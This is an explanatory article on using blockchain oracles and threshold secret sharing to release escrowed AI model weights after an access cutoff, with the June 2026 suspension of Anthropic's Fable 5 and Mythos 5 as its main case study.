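# Blockchain oracles and event-conditioned decryption of escrowed AI weights

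## Escrowed weights, smart contracts and oracles

Event-conditioned release makes a decryption key available only after someone has reported or proved a stated event. It would serve as insurance for a government or company that relies on a foreign AI model. This beneficiary would receive an encrypted copy of the model (the escrowed weights) and could decrypt it if it lost its access.

Most users of a leading model don't have a copy of it. They send requests to the provider's servers, and they lose access if the provider stops answering. A Brookings analysis of middle powers gives the example of June 2026, when a US export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users.

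Businesses can already use conventional escrow. Codekeeper, a company that sells escrow services, describes an arrangement in which an AI vendor makes a deposit with an escrow agent, under a legal contract that lists what the vendor deposits and when the agent may hand it over to a beneficiary. This works tolerably well for bankruptcy but looks weaker against a government order, because the agent is also subject to a government, possibly the same one. The blockchain version is meant to replace the agent's decision with a rule that no single party can stop.

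### Why only the key needs guarding

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that its software uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and the hardware to run them can run the model. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up about 1 terabyte, which can be copied over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours.

The developer can encrypt the whole file with a symmetric key, a short number that both locks and unlocks it. A typical key is 256 bits (32 bytes) long, which allows about 10⁷⁷ different keys, far too many to try one by one. The encrypted file is useless without the key, so it can be stored anywhere, including a commercial data centre or a public file-sharing network. The best place for the beneficiary is its own disks, where a foreign order cannot easily reach the file. The escrow conditions then only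 have to govern the release of a 32-byte key, instead of a terabyte of weights. However, anyone who gets the key can decrypt the whole file, and nobody can lock it again afterwards. Anyone who has kept a copy of the encrypted file can also wait years for the key to leak.

The beneficiary also has to know that the file on its disks is the one the developer deposited. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, or hash, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash. A 32-byte hash can therefore identify a terabyte of data. NVIDIA identifies its published models this way, with a list of every file's hash and one signature over the whole bundle. A hash of an encrypted file shows that the file has not changed since the deposit, but not that it contains a working model.

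### Public keys, signatures and shares

Public-key cryptography uses a pair of keys, one that the owner publishes and one that the owner keeps private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. In an escrow scheme, others can therefore send the beneficiary a secret over a network that anyone can observe.

Key pairs also produce digital signatures. The owner uses the private key to compute a number from a message, which nobody else could have made and anyone can check with the public key. A program that holds the public keys of five approved institutions can verify that a message came from one of them, but not that the message is true.

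Secret sharing splits a key among several key holders. A set number of them, the threshold, can rebuild the key together, and any smaller group learns nothing about it. The standard method is due to the cryptographer Adi Shamir, and small numbers are enough to show it. Take the secret 7, and do all the arithmetic modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and so gets the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. Three key holders receive one point each:

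- f(1) = 10
- f(2) = 13, which leaves 2
- f(3) = 16, which leaves 5

Any two points determine the line. The holders of (1, 10) and (2, 2) calculate the slope, 2 − 10 = −8, which equals 3 modulo 11. They then subtract the slope from 10 to get the line's value at x = 0, which is the secret, 7. The holder of (1, 10) alone cannot work out the secret, because for every possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one line passes through that point. For a threshold of *t*, the dealer uses a curve of degree *t* − 1 instead of a line, and for a 256-bit key, a prime number larger than 2²⁵⁶ replaces 11.

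An escrow might have to last for years, during which key holders will merge, go bankrupt or lose interest. Goyal, Kothapalli and colleagues, in *Storing and retrieving secrets on a blockchain* (2022), point out that ordinary secret sharing is often inadequate when the set of holders changes. They use a variant, dynamic proactive secret sharing, in which the holders regularly refresh their shares and can pass the secret to a new group.

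### What a smart contract lacks

A blockchain is a record that many computers keep in identical copies, with no one of them in charge. A smart contract is a program whose code and data live in that record. *Introduction to smart contracts*, a page on the website of the blockchain Ethereum, describes such programs as following "if this then that" logic, under rules that nobody can change after publication. (In practice developers often put a changeable pointer in front of the program, and whoever controls the pointer can swap the rules. Anyone who relies on an escrow contract would want to know who that is.)

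"If the beneficiary loses access, then release the key" seems to fit this form exactly. It doesn't, for two separate reasons.

A smart contract has no access to events outside the blockchain. It can use only data already in the record, because every computer that runs the contract must arrive at the same result, or the copies of the record diverge. *Oracles*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, gives the example of a program that looks up a currency's price on a website. The price moves between lookups, so different computers get different answers. Checking for a cutoff would be at least as bad. If the contract tested whether a model's servers still responded, a computer in Ohio might get a reply and one in Nairobi an error message.

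An oracle is a service that reports off-chain facts to a smart contract. Part of the oracle is a contract that receives requests and stores answers. The rest consists of reporters, which are computers or institutions that read a source, such as a website, a register or an official statement, and submit what they find. *Oracles* includes a toy example with three approved reporters. A request names a web address and the item to read there, each reporter submits an answer, and the contract accepts an answer once two reporters have submitted it. Every computer on the network can verify that the contract applied this rule, but not that the two reporters told the truth.

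The other reason is that a contract's data are public. The computers that run the contract need its data to check each other's results, so anyone can read them, and a decryption key stored there would be exposed immediately. The contract can record that the key should be released, but the key has to be stored somewhere else.

Cryptographers have mostly answered this by attaching a group of key holders to the blockchain. Benhamouda et al. give the example of someone who publishes a puzzle and hands the solution to a blockchain, which is to reveal it if nobody solves the puzzle within a week. In their system, small committees hold shares of the secret and pass them on to successor committees. Committee members stay anonymous until they have done their work and erased their secrets, which makes them hard to bribe or hack in advance. The design withstands an attacker who controls roughly a quarter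 of the participants at any time. In *Blockchain-based Decentralized Time Lock Machines*, Li, Majumdar and Pournaras (2024) call the general problem conditional information reveal and propose a practical system for the case where the condition is a date. A blockchain can check a date against its own rough clock, but it needs an outside source to report that access to an AI model has been lost.

Witness encryption would also remove the key holders. It would encrypt the weights to a mathematical statement, and anyone with a proof of that statement could decrypt them.

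### From deposit to use

Suppose a developer sets up an escrow for a foreign government, with five reporters, four of whom must agree, and nine key holders with a threshold of six. These numbers are illustrative. If everything works, the process runs as follows.

1. **Deposit.** The developer encrypts the weights under a fresh 256-bit key, gives the beneficiary the encrypted file, and splits the key among the nine holders. The contract stores the hash of the file, the public keys of the beneficiary and the reporters, and the rule for release.
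2. **Event.** The beneficiary loses access to the model. On the blockchain nothing has changed yet.
3. **Report.** The reporters consult their sources. Each one signs a statement that the cutoff has happened and sends it to the contract.
4. **Contract state.** The contract's code checks the signatures and counts them. With four matching reports it changes a recorded value from "closed" to "reported". A challenge window may follow, a period in which others can dispute the report. If nobody succeeds, the value changes to "open".
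5. **Key.** The key holders read the new value. Each encrypts its share to the beneficiary's public key and sends it off, so that onlookers gain nothing. Most would presumably run software that does this automatically, but a holder can always switch the software off, and the contract has no power to prevent that.
6. **Decryption.** With six shares the beneficiary rebuilds the key and decrypts the file that has been on its disks all along.
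7. **Use.** The beneficiary loads the weights onto its own chips. Merely to hold 1 terabyte takes thirteen processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, before anyone has asked the model a question.

Only the fourth step takes place entirely on the blockchain. The others depend on people, institutions and machines outside it, where most failures occur.

### Three ways to fail

A **false release** is the release of the key after a report of a cutoff that did not happen. Four dishonest reporters could cause one, as could four honest reporters who all read the same hacked website. Everyone can see a false release on the blockchain, but nobody can undo it.

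In a **failed release**, a real cutoff occurs but the key holders do not release the key. The reporters may stay silent, a dispute may drag on, or too many key holders may have received a court order. The damage is in principle reversible, since the holders can still release the key a month later. But the beneficiary will have spent that month without the model, which it set up the escrow to avoid.

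An **early leak** is secret decryption without a public report of a cutoff. Six of the nine key holders, or an intruder who has broken into six of their computers, could combine the shares without using the blockchain. The contract would still show "closed", and the leak might never be discovered.

*Oracles* lists correctness and availability among the standards for judging an oracle, which correspond fairly closely to avoiding false and failed releases. Early leaks have no counterpart on that list because they bypass the oracle, so even a perfect oracle would not reduce that risk.

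Raising the threshold also makes the key harder to leak but its release easier to block. With *n* key holders and a threshold of *t*, it takes *t* of them to leak the key and *n* − *t* + 1 to block its release. In the example, it takes six to leak and four to block. If the threshold were eight, any two holders could block the release. The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so the only way to increase both is to add holders, and the extra holders help only if they are hard to corrupt or coerce together.

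### Who has proposed what

As of early December 2026, no published proposal or deployment appears to connect an oracle to the escrowed weights of a frontier model. Related ideas each include some parts of such a system.

The closest proposal on the key-holder side is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note presented as work in progress. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can.) The note sketches a joint project of the United States and eight other founding members: the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. To stop the United States from taking the system for itself, the project would encrypt its model weights and distribute parts to each founding member, if this proves technically feasible,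 and decryption would need the agreement of two-thirds of them. A footnote in the newsletter edition, *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests Shamir's scheme as one way to do this.

The draft gives the United States 52% of the votes and requires a two-thirds majority to release weights, so the treaty does not allow a release without American consent. But if each of the nine members holds one equal share of the key, and two-thirds of the shares are enough to rebuild it, any six of the other eight members could do so despite the voting rule. The note has no oracle or cutoff trigger, and governments decide whether to release the weights.

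*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also describes multi-party keys, as part of model locking. Chips would encrypt a model's weights during training, and a regulator, treaty body or group of safety evaluators would issue the decryption key after assessing the risks. More advanced versions could require several parties to authorise a release jointly. This resembles escrow, but its purpose is to restrict models, and it includes no beneficiary with a right to the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) comes a little closer to escrow, since it suggests that hardware custody of weights could support verifiable international commitments about deployment and access.

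Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss escrow between states, though of money, assets or computing power instead of weights. The United States would place something valuable with a third party and forfeit it if it used powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They see three difficulties: when the depositor should get the resources back, how much is enough, and what stops a country with powerful AI from taking them. The last difficulty applies only partly to weights, since a state cannot seize back an encrypted file of which the beneficiary has ten copies, though it can still target the key holders.

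The closest working system is probably the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard from OPAQUE, a company that runs AI inside hardware-isolated environments. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the weights stay encrypted on the customer's machines until those machines prove that they meet conditions signed by the model's builder. A key broker service sends a single-use challenge, the machine returns signed evidence about its chips and software, and the broker releases the key only if everything matches. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration uses synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, so it tests the logic but not the hardware.

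This is conditional release of a weights key, and it has been implemented in code. But the condition concerns where the model runs, and the builder and the operator of the key broker remain in control throughout. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, written by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, the customer's system must renew its authorisation at set intervals. If the authorisation lapses, the system must stop serving the model and wipe the key. This is close to the opposite of what a state worried about losing access needs, because whoever grants the renewals can cut it off by not granting one.

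## Defining an access cutoff as a trigger

In the example escrow, the key becomes available once four of five reporters have signed a statement that the beneficiary has lost access. "Lost access" must be defined in advance, in words that all five would apply the same way. The best test for such a definition is the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models, which journalists and lawyers documented almost hour by hour. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the suspension was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

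### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released two versions of one model on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon took their report to the government.

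Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the events of Friday 12 June. According to a source at Anthropic, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down at 1 pm Washington time. The company didn't do so, and a letter arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By about 10 pm, users had lost access to Fable 5.

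The letter, from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic "until further notice" to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, according to a Bloomberg story that quotes it, News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not literally order a shutdown, but it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, while its other models, such as Opus 4.8, stayed available. The government may have wanted the blanket shutdown. Lutnick answered "That's the point" when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told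 him the ban meant the model could not be out, according to a journalist's post copied on Backlist.

Lawyers identify the document as an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company confidentially that it now needs a licence for something. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists two legal grounds: a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technologies, and a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department had previously held that using software over the internet is not an export, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the directive's legal backing "novel and uncertain". Legion, a legal-software company, sued on 23 June. An escrow rule that depended on whether the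 cutoff was lawful would have had to wait for a court to decide.

Lutnick restored access in two steps. On 26 June he dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for a list of approved organisations, which he could change "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The controls on Fable 5 remained. Mayer Brown dates this second letter one week after the first, but it came two weeks after. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models and reserved the right to reimpose them, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), an entry in a register of policy changes, gives the same start and end dates.

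Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned only for some US organisations, and in July Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) said Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about international partners. The cutoff therefore lasted 18 days if measured by how long the legal controls were in force, 19 if measured by how long Fable 5 was unavailable, and longer for a foreign organisation that had relied on Mythos 5.

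### Four triggers against the June timeline

The simplest trigger is an automated probe, a program that sends the model a question every few minutes and records whether it gets a reply. AI Pulse's *Claude Fable 5 Status* (2026) describes one that tested Fable 5 every five minutes through Anthropic's interface and through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. Such a probe would have fired correctly on the evening of 12 June, but it would also fire during ordinary outages. Pingoru's *Is Anthropic down?* (2026), a monitoring page, counts 266 incidents at Anthropic between April and about the start of November 2026, more than one a day, with a typical duration of five hours. Many were minor, such as a faulty link to Google Calendar.

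Comparing models helps a little. If Fable 5 fails while Opus 4.8 answers, as happened on 12 June, a general breakdown is unlikely. But a billing error on 17 July, which made Fable 5 unavailable for about 1.2 hours according to IsDown's *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026), would probably have produced the same pattern. A probe that required Opus 4.8 to be working might also have missed the suspension on 23 June, when errors hit several Claude models at once, as The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) reported. Severity ratings would have been misleading, because the billing error is rated "Major", while IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) rates the suspension "Minor".

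Either side could also manipulate a probe. A provider that recognises the reporters' accounts can keep them working while it cuts off the beneficiary, or serve them a weaker model under the old name. The beneficiary can block its own connection or stop paying its bill. Unannounced test accounts in many countries would make manipulation harder for a public model like Fable 5. Nobody outside Glasswing could have tested Mythos 5, so a probe would have had to rely on the partner's own account, and the partner is the party that wants the weights.

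The provider's own statement was a reliable signal in June. Anthropic named the models, the cause and the scope on the same day. Amazon's cloud service posted a matching notice, copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. A trigger based on these statements would have fired within hours, for the right reason. But Anthropic had no weights in escrow, so it had no reason to avoid clear wording. A company that knows its weights will be released if it writes "suspended" can write "temporarily limited" instead, and a government can order it not to publish a statement at all.

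Even Anthropic's candid statements were ambiguous. On 12 June the company called the order a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access as soon as possible, which honest reporters could read as either a cutoff or an interruption. On 1 July it announced that access to both models "is now restored", but according to the text below the announcement, Mythos 5 was back only for a set of US organisations. A reporter that read only the announcement would have recorded the cutoff as over for a foreign partner that still had no access. An intruder could also mislead reporters by posting a false statement on the company's website, unless the reporters accept only signed statements.

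Of the four triggers, waiting for an official notice would have worked worst in June, although it sounds more rigorous. The government does not make is-informed letters public, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) explains, and it didn't publish this one. Everything known about the text came from the press. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported the story the same day. Reuters saw a copy on 15 June, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), and Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Two days later, four members of Congress were still asking Lutnick to confirm what kind of letter he had sent, according to Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude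 Mythos 5* (2026). On 30 June Lutnick publicly announced that the controls "are withdrawn" in a post on X quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), so a trigger that needed an official public statement might have fired on the day the controls ended.

A government can suppress this trigger by keeping the letter confidential, as it usually does. Accepting leaked copies would solve this problem but also allow forgeries, because a scanned letter contains nothing that a contract can verify. A licence requirement also doesn't by itself cut off access, because the department could grant the licence the next day.

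A named panel, say seven people from several countries with a written mandate, could have used all of this evidence together. (An optimistic oracle, which accepts a proposed answer unless someone disputes it in time, is a cheaper way to get some of the same judgement.) By 16 June the panel would have had the company's statement, the failed probes and the text of the letter, which is enough to find that foreign users had lost access because of a government order. It might also have given weight to an unnamed official's statement to Axios that the lockdown could end within weeks, which most programs would ignore. Whether it should then have released the key depends on how its mandate treats temporary cutoffs. The obvious weakness is that a bribed majority could release the key wrongly, and a frightened minority could block a justified release, perhaps just by not turning up.

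### Cases the wording has to settle

People who wanted to bet on the suspension had to write a definition the same day. Mantic (2026) shows a prediction-market question that would resolve to yes if Anthropic publicly stated by 31 July that the public had regained access to Fable 5. Restoring access but excluding foreign customers would not count. The question's author still considered the criteria subjective and promised not to trade on the question for that reason.

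An escrow clause also has to cover cutoffs that affect the provider's own citizens. In June, American users lost access as well, and GovConWire relays a report that parts of the US National Security Agency lost Mythos 5. If the clause applied only when the provider treated the beneficiary worse than its own citizens, the June suspension would not have triggered a release. Any government could then avoid a release by having the model switched off for everyone, at least for a while.

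A clause that depends only on the beneficiary's access closes this loophole, but it would also release the weights of a model that the developer was withdrawing everywhere because it had proved dangerous. An exception for safety recalls seems necessary. However, the US government gave a security reason in June and Anthropic disputed it, so the two would have disagreed from the first evening about whether the exception applied. This is probably the hardest drafting problem, and no automated source can settle it.

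Ordinary retirement of a model can also look like a cutoff. By late October, some of Anthropic's status notices concerned Fable 5.1. A clause that named only Fable 5 would eventually be triggered by the model's routine retirement. If the clause also accepts a successor, it has to specify who decides what counts as a successor.

Access can also get worse without stopping. When Fable 5 returned, it had a new safety filter that flagged harmless coding requests more often. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8 instead, and Anthropic notified the user. On several subscription plans, customers could at first use Fable 5 for only half of their weekly limit. *Fable's Return and Fallout* mentions users who reported degraded performance within days. None of this is a cutoff on a sensible reading, but a provider could keep reducing access until little was left.

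A numerical floor would help. For example, the clause could require the named model to answer at least 80% of the beneficiary's requests, at the contracted volume, and to maintain its score on a fixed set of test tasks. The right percentage depends on the beneficiary, since a cyber-defence agency will trigger the safety filter far more often than a tax office. Test tasks would expose a swap to a much weaker model, but perhaps not to a slightly weaker one. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check model aliases, routing and fallback behaviour to find out which model their systems still call, so even an honest customer may not be sure which model is answering.

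Finally, the beneficiary may deserve to lose its access. Suppose its intelligence service uses the model to attack hospitals in the provider's country, and the provider closes the account. No developer would sign an escrow that released the weights in that case. But if suspensions for breach are exempt, a provider under political pressure can allege a breach, and a beneficiary that wants the weights can commit one and deny it. The clause could require the provider to file its allegation within two days of the suspension and give an arbitrator three weeks to rule. It also needs a default outcome in case the arbitrator misses the deadline. Releasing the weights by default would reward the beneficiary for stalling, while withholding them would reward the provider for doing so.

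### How long to wait

Under a waiting period, the escrow releases the key only after access has been lost for a set time. Unlike a challenge window, the wait applies even when nobody doubts the report. A typical outage lasts five hours, so a wait of only three days would filter out nearly all outages and prevent most false releases caused by technical faults.

Real but temporary cutoffs are much harder to filter out. The report is true, but the release is premature because access later returns and the beneficiary keeps the weights. A seven-day wait would have released the key on 19 June, 12 days before Fable 5 returned. A 14-day wait would have ended on 26 June, the day Lutnick approved the first partners for Mythos 5. A 21-day wait would have kept the key locked for Fable 5.

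One event is too little evidence for setting the wait at 21 days, as a simple model shows. Suppose nine in ten cutoffs are temporary, and the temporary ones last 18 days on average, with the same chance of ending each day. The chance that a temporary cutoff outlasts a wait of *W* days is then e^(−*W*/18), and the share of releases that are premature is 0.9e^(−*W*/18) / (0.9e^(−*W*/18) + 0.1).

| Waiting period | Temporary cutoffs still running | Releases that are premature |
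|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 68% | 86% |
| 14 days | 46% | 81% |
| 30 days | 19% | 63% |
| 60 days | 4% | 24% |
| 90 days | 0.7% | 6% |

All the inputs except the 18 days are invented, and the results depend heavily on them. If only half of all cutoffs were temporary, a 30-day wait would already cut the premature share to 16%. Still, on most plausible inputs, it takes weeks or months to rule out a temporary political dispute, compared with days for an outage.

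If a cutoff is permanent, the beneficiary goes without the model for the whole waiting period. Legion argued in its complaint that "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained after the fact", as quoted in Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. A state that used the model to find vulnerabilities in its own networks could make a similar argument, with more at stake. But Opus 4.8 was available throughout June, and most users could presumably have managed with it for a month or two. A clause could set a shorter wait for cases where the provider withdraws all its models at once.

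Reporters also need to tell the contract whether access has returned during the wait, and reports of a return can be wrong. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Remain Suspended Under US Export-Control Directive* (2026) includes a 22 June correction of the site's earlier story that Fable 5 had come back around 18 June with nationality checks. Two days later, Shah's *Claude Fable 5 Restored* (2026) repeated the story and named Tech Jacks as the source. Thubron's article contains the same false claim. Reporters that read these three sites would have seen apparent agreement and stopped the clock less than a week into the suspension. A status page could have misled them even earlier, since the hosting company Netlify marked its own Fable 5 incident "resolved" on 15 June, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), 16 days before the model returned.

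A provider could also deliberately restart the count by restoring access for an afternoon. Counting total days without access, such as 60 out of any 75, makes this tactic much less useful.

### How the credit-derivatives market decides

Financial markets have a working version of the named panel. A credit default swap is a kind of insurance in which the buyer pays a regular premium and the seller pays out if a borrower defaults. It is sometimes arguable whether the borrower has defaulted, with billions of dollars at stake. Since 2009, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the trade body behind the standard contracts, has left the question to regional Determinations Committees. Each originally had fifteen voting members, made up of ten banks that dealt in the swaps and five investment firms. Twelve members had to agree; otherwise, the question went to outside reviewers.

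ISDA's definitions settle much of the question before a committee meets. A missed payment counts only after a grace period, and normally only if at least $1 million is overdue, so a clerical error at a bank does not trigger the swaps. The evidence must be public and normally come from two sources, which can include news services such as Bloomberg and Reuters. Under a similar standard, the press reports on the Commerce letter would have been sufficient by 16 June, when a rule requiring an official notice could not have been met.

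The committees' best-known dispute concerned Greece in 2012. Greece had agreed with its main private creditors on an exchange that cut the face value of their bonds by more than half, and it had passed a law that would let a majority of bondholders bind the rest. The European Central Bank had already exchanged its own Greek bonds for new ones that would escape the losses. On 1 March the committee for Europe ruled unanimously that no default event had occurred. Many observers found this absurd, and their criticism was strengthened by the fact that the voting banks traded the swaps in question. But the committee was probably right under the wording of the rules, because Greece had not yet forced any bondholder to accept the loss. On 9 March Greece used the new law to do that, and the committee ruled unanimously that day that the swaps should pay. An auction then valued the bonds at 21.5% of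 face value, so swap sellers owed the remaining 78.5%. The same literal reading would date the 12 June cutoff from about 10 pm, when users lost access, instead of 5:21 pm, when the letter arrived.

The refusal of 1 March delayed the buyers by eight days. A mistaken ruling in their favor would have moved money, which a court can order someone to pay back. A mistaken release of the key can't be undone, so an escrow panel should require a large majority for release and let the beneficiary apply again after a refusal. But if release takes twelve votes out of fifteen, any four members can block it, so no government should have jurisdiction over more than three members.

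## How oracle networks turn reports into a recorded fact

The contract in the example escrow only has to count signatures. Working oracle networks need more elaborate mechanisms, because reporters go offline, copy one another and sometimes lie, and the contract still has to record a single answer. Developers built most of these mechanisms to price coins or settle bets. A cutoff is more like a bet than a price, so some of the best-tested mechanisms suit it poorly.

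### A reporting network, step by step

Chainlink runs the dominant oracle network. Its reporters agree on an answer over the internet, then send the contract one joint report, which is much cheaper than a separate transaction from each. *Chainlink Offchain Reporting Protocol 3.0* (Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version of this procedure. A round with 31 reporters runs as follows.

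1. One reporter acts as leader and sends the others a query.
2. Each reporter reads its source, signs what it found and sends this observation to the leader.
3. The leader collects enough signed observations and circulates the whole set.
4. Every reporter applies the same fixed rule to the set, so all honest reporters compute the same result. They exchange signed messages until at least 21 of the 31 have committed to it.
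5. The reporters sign a report of the result. Eleven signatures make it valid.
6. After staggered random delays, which keep the contract from receiving 31 copies at once, reporters send it the signed report. The contract checks the signatures and stores the answer.

If the leader stalls, the other nodes replace it after a timeout. The whole process takes a few hundred milliseconds, which hardly matters for an escrow with a waiting period of weeks.

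Whoever controls the list of reporters can control what an oracle network records. *Chainlink Off-chain Reporting Protocol* (Breidenbach, Cachin et al., 2021) sets out the first version of the protocol, in which the contract's owner can add and remove reporters. The paper leaves open who the owner is, but suggests requiring signatures from several independent parties, or a delay before any change takes effect. The owner of an escrow's list could appoint 31 accomplices and have them report a cutoff that never happened. It is probably safest to require both the developer and the beneficiary to sign every change, although either could then refuse to replace reporters that have gone out of business.

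### How many faulty reporters a network can tolerate

The protocol works as long as fewer than a third of the reporters are faulty, whether they lie, crash or run buggy software. Tolerating *f* faulty reporters requires at least *n* = 3*f* + 1 reporters in total, so a network of 31 can tolerate ten.

If up to *f* of an oracle network's *n* reporters are faulty, those reporters may never answer, so the network has to proceed with *n* − *f* answers. But the missing reporters may all be honest ones with slow connections, in which case all *f* faulty reporters are among those who answered. That leaves *n* − 2*f* honest answers against *f* false ones, and the honest answers are in the majority only if *n* is greater than 3*f*. With 31 reporters, up to 10 of them faulty, the network proceeds with 21 answers, of which at least 11 are honest.

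The same numbers rule out two contradictory results. Any two groups of 21 reporters out of 31 share at least 11 members, and at least one of those is honest and will not commit to both results. In general, the group needs at least (*n* + *f* + 1)/2 reporters, rounded up. For five reporters with one faulty, this gives four, the number used in the example escrow.

For prices, the rule in step 4 is to take the median, the middle value once the observations are in order. Suppose a network of seven reporters, two of them dishonest, proceeds with five observations of a coin's price: 100, 101 and 102 from honest reporters, and 900 from each of the two liars. The mean is about 421, but the median is 102. If the liars submit 1 instead, the median is 100. The liars can therefore shift the result only within the range of honest values.

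For a yes-or-no question, where 1 stands for "cut off" and 0 for "not cut off", the median is the majority's answer. The guarantee still holds, but it is much less useful, because once two honest reporters disagree, the honest range includes both possible answers. Three honest reporters who say "no" outvote two liars who say "yes", but if one of the three misreads a status page and says "yes", the liars win three to two. *SoK* (Eskandari et al., 2021), a survey of 17 oracle systems, recommends using the most common answer instead of the median for data that are not numbers.

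A bare majority is too low a threshold for an irreversible release. An escrow could instead require 21 "yes" votes out of 31. Ten liars could then cause a false release only if 11 honest reporters also voted "yes" by mistake. Twenty-one is the highest threshold that the 21 honest reporters could meet on their own if all ten liars stayed silent about a real cutoff.

Chainlink's contract would not enforce this threshold. It checks for only *f* + 1 signatures, here 11, which is enough to ensure that at least one honest reporter followed the procedure. Anyone who stole 11 signing keys could therefore write a false report without running the procedure. Requiring fewer signatures keeps the report short, which saves fees. A single Ethereum transaction can cost tens or hundreds of dollars, according to Breidenbach and colleagues, and a price feed needs one for every update. An escrow would probably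 report a cutoff at most once, so it can afford a contract that checks 21 individual signatures.

### Thirty-one reporters and one source

A limit on the number of faulty reporters gives no protection when honest ones all make the same mistake. Suppose each of 31 reporters is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that a majority, 16 or more, are wrong together is

Σ C(31, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(31−*k*), summed from *k* = 16 to 31,

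where C(31, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* reporters out of 31. The total is about 2 in 10 trillion. If all 31 read the same website, and the website is wrong 5% of the time, the chance is 5%.

Most real networks would fall in between. The table splits the 31 reporters as evenly as possible among a number of independent sources, each wrong 5% of the time.

| Independent sources | Chance that 16 or more reporters are wrong |
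|---|---|
| 31 | about 2 in 10 trillion |
| 5 | 0.12% |
| 3 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 5% |

With three sources, adding another thousand reporters would barely change the result, while adding two more sources would cut the risk to about a sixth. It is hard, however, to know how many sources are independent. Of the three websites that wrongly reported Fable 5's return in June, at least one had relied on another, so a careful reporter should have counted those two as one.

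Reporters can also copy from each other. In what Eskandari and colleagues call a mirroring attack, a reporter waits for someone else's answer and repeats it, which saves work and ensures that its answer doesn't stand out. To prevent this, oracle networks usually have each reporter first publish a commitment, which is a hash of its answer combined with a random number. Reporters reveal their answers and random numbers only after everyone has committed. They can still all rely on the same source, such as a single news agency.

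Sources can also agree because someone has tampered with what they measure. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) describes a case from carbon markets in which a landowner is paid for carbon in the soil and can bias the measurement by drying the site, even though the sensors work properly. Comparing the sensors can reveal the manipulation if different types respond differently to the drying, but if they all respond equally, nobody can tell it from a real increase in carbon. A provider could mislead an oracle in a similar way by keeping the reporters' test accounts running while cutting off the beneficiary. More test accounts of the same kind would not help, but a complaint from the beneficiary or a report from a customer in the same country might.

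### Proving what a website said

A reporter that claims to have read a notice on Anthropic's website could have made it up, and a saved copy of the page would not prove otherwise, even if the connection was secure. When a browser connects to a website over HTTPS, the TLS protocol uses a certificate to show the browser that it has reached the right server. The browser and server then agree on secret keys that protect everything they send. Because both hold the same keys, the browser's owner could forge a reply from the server, and an outsider could not tell it from a real one.

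*Town Crier* (Zhang, Cecchetti and colleagues, 2016) solves this with SGX, a feature of Intel processors that runs a program in an isolated area and is meant to keep even the machine's owner from altering it. A smart contract sends a request to the Town Crier contract, which passes it to a server running such a program. The program visits the HTTPS site, extracts the relevant item and returns it with evidence of where it came from. According to Town Crier's website, users "need only believe that SGX is properly implemented". An escrow meant to withstand US government orders would therefore rely on Intel, an American company.

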